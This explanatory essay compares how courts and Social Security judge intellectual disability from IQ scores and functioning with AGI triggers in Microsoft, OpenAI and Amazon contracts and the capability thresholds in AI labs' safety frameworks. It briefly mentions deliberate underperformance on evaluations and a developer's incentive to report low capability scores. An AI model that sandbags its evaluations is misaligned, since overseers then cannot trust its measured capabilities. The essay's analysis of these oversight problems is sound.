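A clinician who can't tell from a score of 72 whether someone falls above or below the cutoff can gather more evidence and revise the diagnosis later. American courts and benefit offices use the same IQ tests and much the same evidence about daily life, but they must decide yes or no. A state may not execute a prisoner who proves intellectual disability, and a benefits claimant whose impairment is severe enough gets a monthly payment.

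### Atkins leaves the definition to the states

In 1989 the Supreme Court let states execute people with intellectual disability if sentencers could weigh the disability as a reason for leniency. The Court reversed that position in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), holding that such executions violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarizes the Court's two main reasons. Retribution should match a person's blame, and intellectual disability reduces blame. Deterrence works only on people who can weigh consequences and control themselves, and intellectual disability makes both harder.

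The Court left it to the states to define the disability, though it mentioned clinical definitions with three parts (low intellectual functioning, limited adaptive functioning and onset before 18). Alabama's courts settled on an IQ of 70 or below, significant or substantial deficits in adaptive behavior, and the appearance of both before 18. The prisoner has to prove all three by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning each is more likely than not.

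At Atkins's trial, one psychologist reported an IQ of 59 and mild intellectual disability, while another thought he was of at least average intelligence.

### Hall and Moore bring in measurement error

Florida used to require a score of 70 or below before its courts would hear any evidence about a prisoner's functioning. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the prisoner had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, so he did not meet the requirement. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because Florida had treated the score as conclusive, which clinicians would not do, and had ignored its standard error of measurement. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," the Court wrote. States could keep a cutoff of 70, but they had to let a prisoner present evidence about adaptive functioning if the margin of error around his score reached 70.

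The Court did not specify how wide the range should be. On a test with a standard error of 3 points, a range of one standard error reaches 70 for anyone who scores 73 or less. A range of two standard errors, the usual 95% range, reaches 70 for anyone who scores 76 or less.

The prisoner in *Moore v. Texas* (2017) had seven IQ scores. The Texas appeals court rejected five as unreliable and kept a 74 and a 78, which average 76. Six of his scores averaged 70.66, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the choice of which tests to count mattered more than the measurement error in any one test. With measurement error, the 74 represented a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court reasoned that Moore may have been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly, so his true IQ was probably in the upper part of that range. The Supreme Court held that courts can't use facts about the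 individual to narrow the range, and that Texas had to consider his adaptive functioning.

The Supreme Court also criticized how the Texas court had assessed Moore's adaptive functioning, because it emphasized what he could do instead of what he couldn't and relied on his behavior in prison. The Texas court reconsidered and again found that he was not intellectually disabled. In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that decision too and concluded that he was.

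### Joseph Smith's five tests

Neither case settled how courts should treat several slightly different IQ scores, but Joseph Smith's case seemed likely to. Smith murdered Durk Van Dam during a robbery in Alabama in 1997, and a judge sentenced him to death. He had scored 75 and 74 on IQ tests at school, where staff also classified him as intellectually disabled in seventh grade. He scored 72 before his sentencing. Years after *Atkins*, he scored 78 on a test given by his own expert and 74 on one given by the state's.

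Alabama's courts rejected Smith's claim, and the federal district court at first did too. After an appeal and a new hearing, it ruled for him in 2021. The court called his intellectual functioning a "close case". His score of 72 could mean an IQ as low as 69, and his other scores were not high enough for the court to dismiss the 72 as an outlier. The court therefore looked at his school records, his family's testimony, his own testimony and other psychological tests, and found that he met all three parts of Alabama's definition of intellectual disability.

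The experts had mostly the same data but disagreed about what it meant. The state's expert placed Smith in the low average range and thought his uneven subscores suggested a learning disability more than an intellectual disability. He also noted that Smith understood sentences at an eleventh-grade level, which he considered totally inconsistent with intellectual disability. Smith's experts thought his scores, considered with their error ranges and his difficulties in daily life, were consistent with mild intellectual disability.

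A federal appeals court upheld the finding. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of multiple IQ scores. After hearing argument, it dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* on May 21, 2026, as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case. The Court did not rule on the merits, so Smith keeps his win in the lower courts and the question about multiple scores is still open. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote in support of the dismissal. Justice Alito wrote the main dissent, and three other Justices joined all or most of it. The remaining three Justices gave no reasons.

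### What the five scores add up to

Smith's median score is 74 and his average is 74.6. Psychologists can also calculate a composite, a single score that accounts for how strongly the tests correlate. Alito recommends this method as mathematically rigorous, but no expert used it at Smith's hearing.

The calculation below is an illustration and was not part of the case. It assumes that every pair of tests has the same correlation, r, and that the tests differ only through random error, so r is also the reliability of each test.

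1. Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below the average of 100, or 127 points in total.
2. Across the population, the sum of five such scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √(5 + 20r).
3. Putting Smith's total back on the usual IQ scale gives a composite of 100 − 127/√(5 + 20r).
4. The reliability of the composite is 5r/(1 + 4r), so its standard error is 15 × √((1 − r)/(1 + 4r)).

With r = 0.90, the composite is 100 − 127/√23, or about 73.5, and its standard error is 2.2 points.

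| Assumed correlation | Composite | Standard error | 95% range | Does it reach 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 72.9 | 2.8 | 67 to 78 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 73.5 | 2.2 | 69 to 78 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 71 to 77 | No |

Alito would let a court reject a claim on the composite score alone unless the score's range reaches 70. Smith's range stops reaching 70 when the assumed correlation between his tests is somewhere between 0.92 and 0.93. That is a very fine distinction to draw from tests taken over some 35 years, two of them when he was a schoolboy. The range also depends on why the tests don't correlate perfectly. If they correlate at 0.90 because they measure slightly different abilities, and each has a reliability of 0.96, the range narrows to about 71 to 76 and no longer includes 70. With a formula, the experts would still have disagreed, but about a narrower question.

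However, a range that reaches 70 is far from proof that someone's IQ is 70 or below. Taking the bell curve around the composite at face value, the chance that Smith's true score is that low is only about 6% at a correlation of 0.90 and about 15% at 0.85. On the scores alone, Smith would lose in every row of the table, so his case depended on whether a court may use other evidence to decide that his intellectual functioning was low enough.

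### Sotomayor's case for weighing everything

Sotomayor argues that when scores lie near the cutoff, a court should read each with its error range, hear from experts on what the scores mean, and consider how the person actually functions. She argues that *Hall* and *Moore* took this approach, since the Court required that the prisoners' functioning be considered even though both had several scores above 70. She cites professional guidance that supports her view. The American Psychological Association's handbook suggests that clinicians look at the 95% range for each score and interpret the whole set using clinical judgment. The AAIDD told the Court that no single method for combining scores is mandatory.

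She argued in part that this was the wrong case for making a rule. Both sides agreed that the Constitution doesn't prescribe a formula, and Alabama had not asked the trial court to use one. She also saw no sign that lower courts were confused. Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in 12 years in which courts evaluated multiple scores.

She also doubted that the Court could choose well between methods about which experts disagree. Alito, for example, cites research suggesting that a person's higher scores are more accurate, while the AAIDD maintains that when all of someone's scores are far below 100, the true score is probably even lower. The AAIDD attributes this to regression to the mean, which is a little confusing because that term usually refers to extreme scores drifting back toward the average. But the composites above are indeed lower than Smith's average of 74.6, because scoring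 in the mid-70s on five tests is rarer than doing so on one.

### Alito's case for a number

Alito first objects to the appeals court's reasoning, which at one stage seemed to treat the bottom of the range around the lowest score as enough to satisfy the IQ requirement. He imagines a student who takes twelve tests and gets five scores of 100, five in the 90s, one in the 80s and one 71. Under that rule, no court could reject the student's claim on IQ alone.

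He is right about the statistics. If someone with a true score of 76 takes a test with a standard error of 3, the chance of scoring 73 or below, low enough for a range of one standard error to reach 70, is about 16%. Over five tests, the chance of at least one such score is about 58%. People would become more likely to qualify simply by taking more tests. But the appeals court disowned this rule in 2024, so the objection has limited force against the judgment the Supreme Court was reviewing.

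Alito's objection to using everyday functioning as evidence of IQ applies more directly. Under *Moore*, courts may not use a prisoner's depression on the day of the test to raise their estimate of his IQ. Alito argues that they should not be able to lower it based on the prisoner's trouble buying groceries or keeping a bank account. Sotomayor replies that the district court never adjusted a score, but accepted the full score ranges, found them inconclusive and looked for more evidence.

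Alito also thinks these cases become "battles of experts" without a numerical rule. He points out that both lower courts admitted that the outcome of Smith's case depended largely on which expert the judge believed. *Atkins* was supposed to replace case-by-case judgments with a rule for a whole category of people. He argues that the reason for having a categorical rule disappears if a detailed study of each prisoner's life decides the outcome.

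Finally, Alito argues that evidence of adaptive functioning has little to do with whether someone deserves to die. Before *Atkins*, a jury could ask directly whether a disability had affected a person's self-control or understanding of right and wrong. An assessment of adaptive functioning looks at things like how much the person earned or whether he cooked his own food. Justice Thomas joined Alito's opinion but went further in his own, arguing that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

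The argument about purpose is strong, because clinicians ask about cooking largely to find out whether someone needs help with it. But the argument also counts against using IQ. The difference between a score of 69 and a score of 74 is very weak evidence of whether a man could control himself on a particular night. Some adaptive skills are also more relevant to culpability than cooking is. Skills such as following rules and avoiding being exploited could matter when someone commits a crime with an accomplice.

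The argument about experts is weaker. Relying on a number reduces their influence but does not remove it, as the composite shows, and Sotomayor notes that one of the methods Alito accepts is an expert's judgment about where the scores cluster. Agreement between experts also does not guarantee the result they recommend. A month after dismissing Smith's case, the Court declined to hear an appeal from Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate* (Runnels, 2026) reports that attorneys and experts on both sides agreed that a state court should hear his evidence of disability. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case in capital case* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that experts for both the state and the defense had found him ineligible for execution, and that Texas will probably execute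 him anyway.

Much of the trouble in Smith's case came from choices that nobody had made beforehand. The drafters of an AI trigger based on several benchmarks would need to specify which tests count, how to combine them, how wide an error range to use, and whether the party invoking the trigger must prove that a system has crossed the threshold or only that it may have. These choices are much easier to agree on before anyone knows the scores.

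### Faking low ability

A prisoner facing execution has a reason to do badly on an IQ test. Alito trusts higher scores more because, he says, several causes of error tend to lower scores, including malingering (deliberate underperformance), anxiety and lack of sleep. Sotomayor quotes a specialist who calls it a false belief that people can never score above their true IQ. Alito's view is also in tension with his argument that the middle of an error range is more likely than its ends, which assumes that scores form a bell curve centered on the true IQ. If most errors lowered scores, the curve would center below the true IQ.

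The requirement that the disability began in childhood offers some protection against faking, because it leads courts to consult records that teachers and doctors made before there was any reason to cheat. Smith's school scores of 75 and 74 date from long before the murder. His scores rose from an average of 73.7 on the three tests before *Atkins* to 76 on the two after it, whereas one would expect them to fall if he had started faking once a low score could save his life. This isn't conclusive, since his lowest score came just before sentencing, when evidence of disability could already help him.

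An AI developer that wanted to avoid costly safeguards would have a similar incentive to report low scores and could get them by testing its system with poor instructions or few tools.

### How Social Security judges the ability to work

Death penalty cases are rare and lawyers fight over each one for years. The American disability benefits system has to apply written standards to far more people. Its rules for intellectual disability are in a section called listing 12.05, which the Social Security Administration's *Mental Disorders* (2017) sets out. A claimant who is able to take an IQ test must meet three requirements:

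- a full-scale IQ of 70 or below, or of 71 to 75 with a verbal or performance score of 70 or below
- significant deficits in current adaptive functioning
- evidence that the disorder began before age 22

There is a separate route for people who can't take the test and who depend on others for needs such as eating and bathing. For borderline scores, the IQ requirement calls for a second score, whereas *Hall* calls for evidence about the person's life. A claimant with a full-scale score of 76 can't meet this listing, however badly they function, but may still qualify under other rules.

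For the adaptive requirement, adjudicators rate four areas of mental functioning that people use at work:

- **Understanding, remembering or applying information**, such as following simple spoken instructions, or noticing and correcting a mistake.
- **Interacting with others**, such as asking for help when necessary and responding to criticism.
- **Concentrating, persisting or maintaining pace**, such as finishing tasks on time and working a full day without extra breaks.
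- **Adapting or managing oneself**, such as coping with changes and taking precautions against hazards.

Each area gets one of five ratings: none, mild, moderate, marked or extreme. The ratings describe how limited someone is in functioning "independently, appropriately, effectively, and on a sustained basis". A marked limitation means the person's ability to function this way is seriously limited, and an extreme one means the person cannot function this way. A claimant needs an extreme limitation in one area or marked limitations in two.

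In every area except interacting with others, the overall rating matches the most limited part. A man who concentrates well but is seriously limited in keeping pace has a marked limitation in the area that covers both, because a work task requires both. Most benchmark scores, by contrast, are averages, so an AI system that is excellent at most steps of a job and very bad at one can still score well.

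The standard for disability benefits is whether a person can work on a "regular and continuing basis", meaning eight hours a day, five days a week, or an equivalent schedule. Someone whose condition comes and goes may manage a job for several weeks or months and still be unable to keep it up. Adjudicators therefore may not conclude that a person can work solely because of a good period, or that a person is disabled solely because of a bad one.

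Adjudicators also give less weight to success that depended on help. The more support or structure a person needs to function, the more limited the adjudicator will find them to be. When a claimant has had a job, the adjudicator considers whether it was in a supported setting, whether the claimant needed more supervision than other employees, how their duties compared with those of others in the same job, how long they took to learn the duties, and why the job ended. An employer could ask almost all of these questions about an AI system that had worked in an accounts department for three months.

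### Whether two adjudicators would agree

The four areas are specific, but the ratings are imprecise enough that two careful people could read the same file and disagree. A moderate limitation means that functioning is "fair", and a marked limitation means that it is "seriously limited". The agency does not require a standardized adaptive scale, and when a file includes one, adjudicators weigh the result with the other evidence. They can therefore consider things that a scale misses, such as an unusually patient employer, but they lose the consistency that standard questions and norms provide.

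Requiring two marked limitations can make disagreements between adjudicators more consequential. Suppose a claimant is near the line in two areas and clearly short of it in the others, and any adjudicator has a 70% chance of rating each borderline area as marked, independently of the other. The chance of meeting the requirement is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so two adjudicators would reach different outcomes about half the time. The real rate of disagreement could be much lower, because most claimants aren't this close to the line and the evidence for one area often bears on another. The rules don't include any check on how often adjudicators agree, but an AI trigger based on human ratings would need one from the start.

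Social Security handles doubtful IQ scores in a more disciplined way. Adjudicators generally presume that a score is accurate unless something in the record suggests otherwise, such as a comment from the person who gave the test, an inconsistent earlier score or information about daily life. Only specialists and the agency's medical and psychological experts may then conclude that the score is wrong, and they must support that conclusion with evidence. Daily functioning can therefore be evidence against a test score in a disability case, which Alito would not allow in a death penalty case.

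### Earnings as a cheap measure of capacity

Social Security also has a much simpler test, based on earnings. To get disability benefits, a person must be unable to do what the law calls substantial gainful activity, and the agency ordinarily assumes that anyone who earns more than a set amount is doing it. In 2026 the limit is $1,690 a month, or $2,830 for people who are blind, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. The agency first subtracts work expenses that result from the impairment from the person's earnings. A trigger based on an AI system's earnings could similarly subtract the cost of the people who check and correct its work.

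Pay records are easier to verify than a rating of someone's pace, but earnings measure capacity only roughly. Someone who could work full time but chooses to work two mornings a week may stay under the limit. Congress chose to set a higher limit for blind people, so a deaf person who earns $2,000 a month is over the limit, while a blind person who earns the same amount in the same job is under it. A fixed sum also goes out of date. The limit for people who aren't blind stayed at $300 from 1980 through 1989 and at $500 from 1990 until the middle of 1999. It now generally rises with average wages.

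The Social Security Administration's *Earnings trigger a trial work period* describes a period in which people can work without the agency treating that work as showing that their disability has ended. The period lasts until they have worked in at least nine months out of any 60, so a good month or two does not end their benefits. In 2026, a month counts if earnings exceed $1,210. The nine months don't have to be consecutive, and the rule does not apply to Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit. The agency describes the period as an incentive to try working, so its length is not evidence of how long it takes to establish that someone can hold a job.

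## AGI triggers in commercial contracts

Social Security treats earnings as an easily measured sign that someone can work. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft reportedly once used profit similarly, as a test of whether OpenAI had built AGI. This test was one version of a contract clause that lasted from 2019 to 2026, and a lot of money depended on the clause. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to trial testimony reported by Quartz (2026).

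### From a charter to a license

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promised to try to make it benefit everyone. OpenAI could keep that promise without knowing the exact day AGI arrived, so a loose definition was good enough.

OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft made the date of AGI commercially important. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

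An early finding of AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology for itself, while a late one would have prolonged Microsoft's license. The people making the finding sat on OpenAI's board, so they governed the company that stood to gain from an early one. However, they ran a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and the clause makes most sense as a way to keep a very powerful system out of a commercial license. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power, which gave it a reason not to declare AGI too soon.

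### The reported $100 billion test

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI contained a financial test. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and the report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, the contract also used the Charter's phrase about economically valuable work. The profit figure may therefore have been a way to apply the Charter's definition rather than replace it.

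Other outlets described the test in ways that could lead to different outcomes. In heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, a model counts as AGI once it passes the $100 billion mark, whereas "ability to generate" could describe a system that had not yet earned anything. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure meant annual profits and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever". If the figure meant total profits instead, OpenAI would still have needed 25 years to reach it at its expected 2024 revenue of about $4 billion, even with no costs.

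The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a condition for paying investors than as a measure of intelligence. A system that could generate that much money could cover everything the early investors were due, and Microsoft would then lose much less if its license ended. The threshold therefore protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI.

### Profit as a measure of functioning

Profit does have some advantages. It comes from customers who pay for actual work, and accountants can audit it. It also reflects some of the human support a system needs. If the developer employs people to correct the system's output, their wages reduce the developer's profit. If customers have to correct it themselves, they will pay less. Benchmark scores usually leave out both costs.

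But a company can make a large profit without any general ability. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mostly from revaluing its investments, according to FashionUnited's *Amazon Q2 net sales jump 20 percent as cloud and retail surge* (2026). Two such quarters would exceed $100 billion without any AI system doing anything new. The reported OpenAI test would presumably exclude these gains, because it referred to profits that OpenAI's systems could generate. It might not exclude profits from a system that did one narrow thing in a big enough market, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

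A general system can also make no profit. Suppose a developer built a model that could do most office work and let anyone download it for free. The model would be just as capable as if the developer had charged for it. Competition can also reduce profit, since companies selling equally good systems would push the price down toward the cost of running them. Heavy spending can delay profit too. Windows Central reported that OpenAI could lose $44 billion before making any.

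The phrase "ability to generate" covers some of these cases, because the developer of the free model could argue that the model would have earned $100 billion at a normal price. However, somebody would then have to forecast the profit, and accountants can't audit a forecast the way they audit a year's accounts.

### The panel, and then the dates

In October 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced new terms under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, which the 2019 clause had excluded.

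OpenAI still stood to gain from an early finding that it had reached AGI. At the 20% revenue share reported in 2024 and an assumed $50 billion in annual revenue, it would save $10 billion for each year of payments avoided. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI alone could previously decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to worry about a premature declaration based on a high-performing model. The panel made such a declaration less likely. But *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* (The Decoder) points out that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria they would use or what AGI meant. Without a definition or criteria, even an impartial panel would have nothing definite to check.

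In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved were unchanged. They did not publish the definition, so it is unclear whether the profit test was still part of it.

Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Neither side can now gain on these payments from an early or late finding that AGI has been reached. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

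| Version | What was measured | Who decided | What a finding would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 license | AGI, with only the Charter's definition public | OpenAI's board, as described in 2023 | Microsoft's license, for AGI systems |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in total profits | OpenAI, reportedly | Certain Microsoft rights |
| October 2025 | AGI, under an undisclosed definition | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods |
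| April 2026 | Nothing, for payments | Nobody; dates and a cap apply | Nothing, for payments |

Willison and the journalist Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. Their inference is sound for the payments, but the April announcement does not mention Microsoft's access to research methods, so that part of the trigger may still apply.

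### Was "economically valuable work" ever testable?

The Charter's definition lacks details an assessor would need to apply it. It does not specify whether "most" economically valuable work is measured by occupations or by wages, so a system that outperforms people in 60% of occupations might not qualify if those occupations account for only 45% of all wages. It also leaves unclear whether physical work counts, whether the system must beat the average worker or the best one, and whether it must do so on quality alone or also on cost. "Highly autonomous" implies some limit on human help, but the definition does not state that limit.

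The economy would also change while the assessor was measuring it. When a system does a job cheaply, the price of that work tends to fall, so the job may account for less of the economy's value. A system could keep taking over jobs without reaching half of the work that was valuable at the time. Contract drafters could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and the weight of each as of the signing date.

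OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised some of these questions. In an interview quoted by Sherwood News, he wondered whether AGI should match the best people in a field or the 98th percentile, and how autonomous it should be, and said he had no "deep, precise answers". He thought many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a great remote software engineer, though that is only one occupation. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to define what that meant when they got there. That can work for a research team, but the parties to a contract need to agree on a definition before they know the result.

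The published definition was never specific enough to test. It was roughly as developed as Doll's concept of "social incompetence" was before he and his successors wrote a list of behaviors and rules for scoring them. The private contract may have been more precise, but if the companies had a workable measure of economically valuable work in 2023, it is hard to see why they would have needed a profit figure.

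### Amazon's $35 billion

A second possible AGI trigger would have had the opposite effect, starting a payment. On February 25, 2026, The Information reported that Amazon might invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI either reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. The terms were still under negotiation, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Sharma, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*).

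The companies signed two days later, and a redacted version of Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) is public. Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI moved toward a listing, or within five business days of receiving notice of a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is redacted. OpenAI was responsible for sending the notice. Amazon's obligation would expire at the end of 2028, and it could buy any of the shares earlier. Under the visible text, disputes go to the Delaware courts, and there is no provision for an expert panel.

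In a joint interview with Altman and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, the interviewer asked whether the new deals had AGI terms like Microsoft's. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that, like, you know, stop when AGI gets reached" (CNBC, 2026). He seemed to be denying that the Amazon deal had an AGI condition, and GeekWire took his answer as a signal that the hidden milestone was not AGI. But Altman ruled out only deals that stop at AGI, and Amazon's payment would have started at the milestone. Jassy said only that the money would come "when certain milestones are met".

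The documents therefore show that a secret milestone existed but do not identify it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) later described the alternative to a listing as a technological milestone, which fits The Information's report. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had two financial reasons in the spring of 2026 to declare AGI early, because doing so could have ended its payments to Microsoft and brought in $35 billion from Amazon. The two contracts could also have defined AGI differently, so that the same system met the first definition but not the second.

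Amazon invested the $35 billion anyway, with $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor made the required breakthrough, according to a Chinese-language account by 张, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April, which cleared the way for Amazon to provide cloud services to OpenAI. The change to the Microsoft contract appears to have mattered more to Amazon than the milestone did.

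### Why the parties chose dates

OpenAI's stated reasons for the April amendment were simplicity, flexibility and certainty. Foley quotes analysts who pointed to regulators' worries about Microsoft locking in customers, and to a general move away from relying on one AI supplier. None of them mentioned the difficulty of measuring AGI. The companies also changed several other terms, so the amendment is weak evidence that capability triggers can't work.

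The timing suggests that the vague trigger had become a financial risk. A poorly defined AGI trigger matters little while both sides think AGI is decades away. By February 2026, Altman was calling AGI "a near term thing", and each major new model could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

Even so, two companies will not always prefer a fixed schedule. Suppose the payments are $10 billion a year, OpenAI expects the panel to verify AGI in three years, and Microsoft expects it to take seven. OpenAI then expects to pay $30 billion and Microsoft expects to receive $70 billion, so no fixed total looks better to both. They would agree on one only if their forecasts were closer, they disliked the risk, or they traded something else. In their actual deal, OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share.

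Anyone can check a fixed date, but it stays the same no matter when AGI arrives. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, it will still pay Microsoft until 2030 or until it reaches the cap. That may be acceptable for dividing money. But a fixed date would not have kept AGI out of a commercial license, and it would not work for safety thresholds, where the danger depends on what a system can do.

### What a performance-based clause would have needed

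To replace the profit test with one based on observed work, the companies would have had to agree on a list of jobs, a group of workers for comparison, a limit on human help and a period of observation. They would also have needed assessors who had no stake in the result and had access to records of the system's work, including its failures. Researchers have begun to measure AI systems on real work, but the clause would still have had to specify how to turn those measurements into a yes or no.

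The October 2025 version already kept a deadlocked panel from extending Microsoft's access to research methods forever, because that access would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

The companies could also have made the payments depend less on a single finding. For example, the revenue share could start at 20% and fall in proportion to how much of the listed work OpenAI's systems do better than people, reaching 10% at half of the work. With $50 billion in annual revenue, a disagreement over one percentage point of the work would affect $100 million a year in payments. Under an all-or-nothing clause, the same disagreement could affect $10 billion a year if it decided whether the system passed. The parties would still argue, but they would have less reason to fight over every borderline task.

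A better measure would not have stopped the parties from dropping the clause once both wanted to. Amazon's agreement with OpenAI lets the two companies amend any term in writing and gives nobody else a right to enforce it. If a trigger is meant to protect the public as well as the companies, someone outside the deal needs the power to object to its removal.

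## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and in law

The two parties to the Microsoft contract had opposing interests, so each had a reason to watch the other. An AI developer usually writes its safety framework alone, listing the capabilities it considers dangerous and how it plans to handle them. The company sets the thresholds, judges its own models against them, and can rewrite the text.

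None of the three leading frameworks uses AGI as a threshold. Their closest equivalent is a threshold for automating AI research, on the theory that if AI speeds up its own development, every other danger could arrive sooner.

### Three thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it remained the foundation of the company's approach.

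| Threshold | Key words | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Equivalence to human workers | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports |
| Anthropic, second route | "double the rate of progress" | Observed or expected acceleration | The same |
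| Google DeepMind, acceleration | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Observed acceleration | Security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | Equivalence to human workers | Security level 4 |
| OpenAI, High | Like giving each researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Equivalence to a human worker | Safeguards before release |
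| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Superiority to human workers, or observed acceleration | Safeguards during development too |

(The security levels come from a scale by the research organization RAND for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it.)

These thresholds are all descriptions of functioning rather than test scores, so AI companies have already made the change that psychiatrists made in 2013. But the companies have nothing like the Vineland's scoring rules, and small differences in wording could produce different answers about the same system. A lab that sustained three times its earlier pace would exceed Anthropic's factor of two but not reach OpenAI's factor of five, and nobody outside Google could be sure whether it met Google DeepMind's standard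 of "substantially". A system that did all of a lab's research at four times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's first route, which allows costs up to five times as high, but probably not Google DeepMind's requirement of "approximately comparable" costs.

Test results still serve as evidence. Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations and sets alert levels that a model should reach before the threshold itself. For research automation, it may also use records of how much AI has sped up the company's own work. It reasons that outsiders may try harder than Google to get help with weapons from a model, but are unlikely to try harder to use one for AI research. This is a good argument for real-world evidence in this domain, because the developer's ordinary use of the model is already close to the most anyone can get from it.

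Insiders make the final decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers posing similar risks. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function", and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior management decides. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, hacking and deliberate underperformance but none for self-improvement.

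### How Anthropic reached its threshold

Anthropic's second route requires the rate of progress to double, so that two years of progress happen in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Because progress in AI multiplies, a year at twice that rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three model generations, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to steepen further.

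This last condition resembles Doll's "due to" and has caused similar trouble. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026, partly because it was unclear whether AI that only offsets a slowdown in research should count. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find and research would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools double its speed. The lab then progresses as fast as before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the trend might continue. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

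Anthropic measures the pace of progress by combining scores on hundreds of benchmarks into one index, using item response theory, the method behind the Diagnostic Adaptive Behavior Scale. It then compares the slope of recent progress with the slope before a chosen date. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report accompanying the model) that the recent slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date chosen. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely on the index, a problem that some adaptive behavior scales share.

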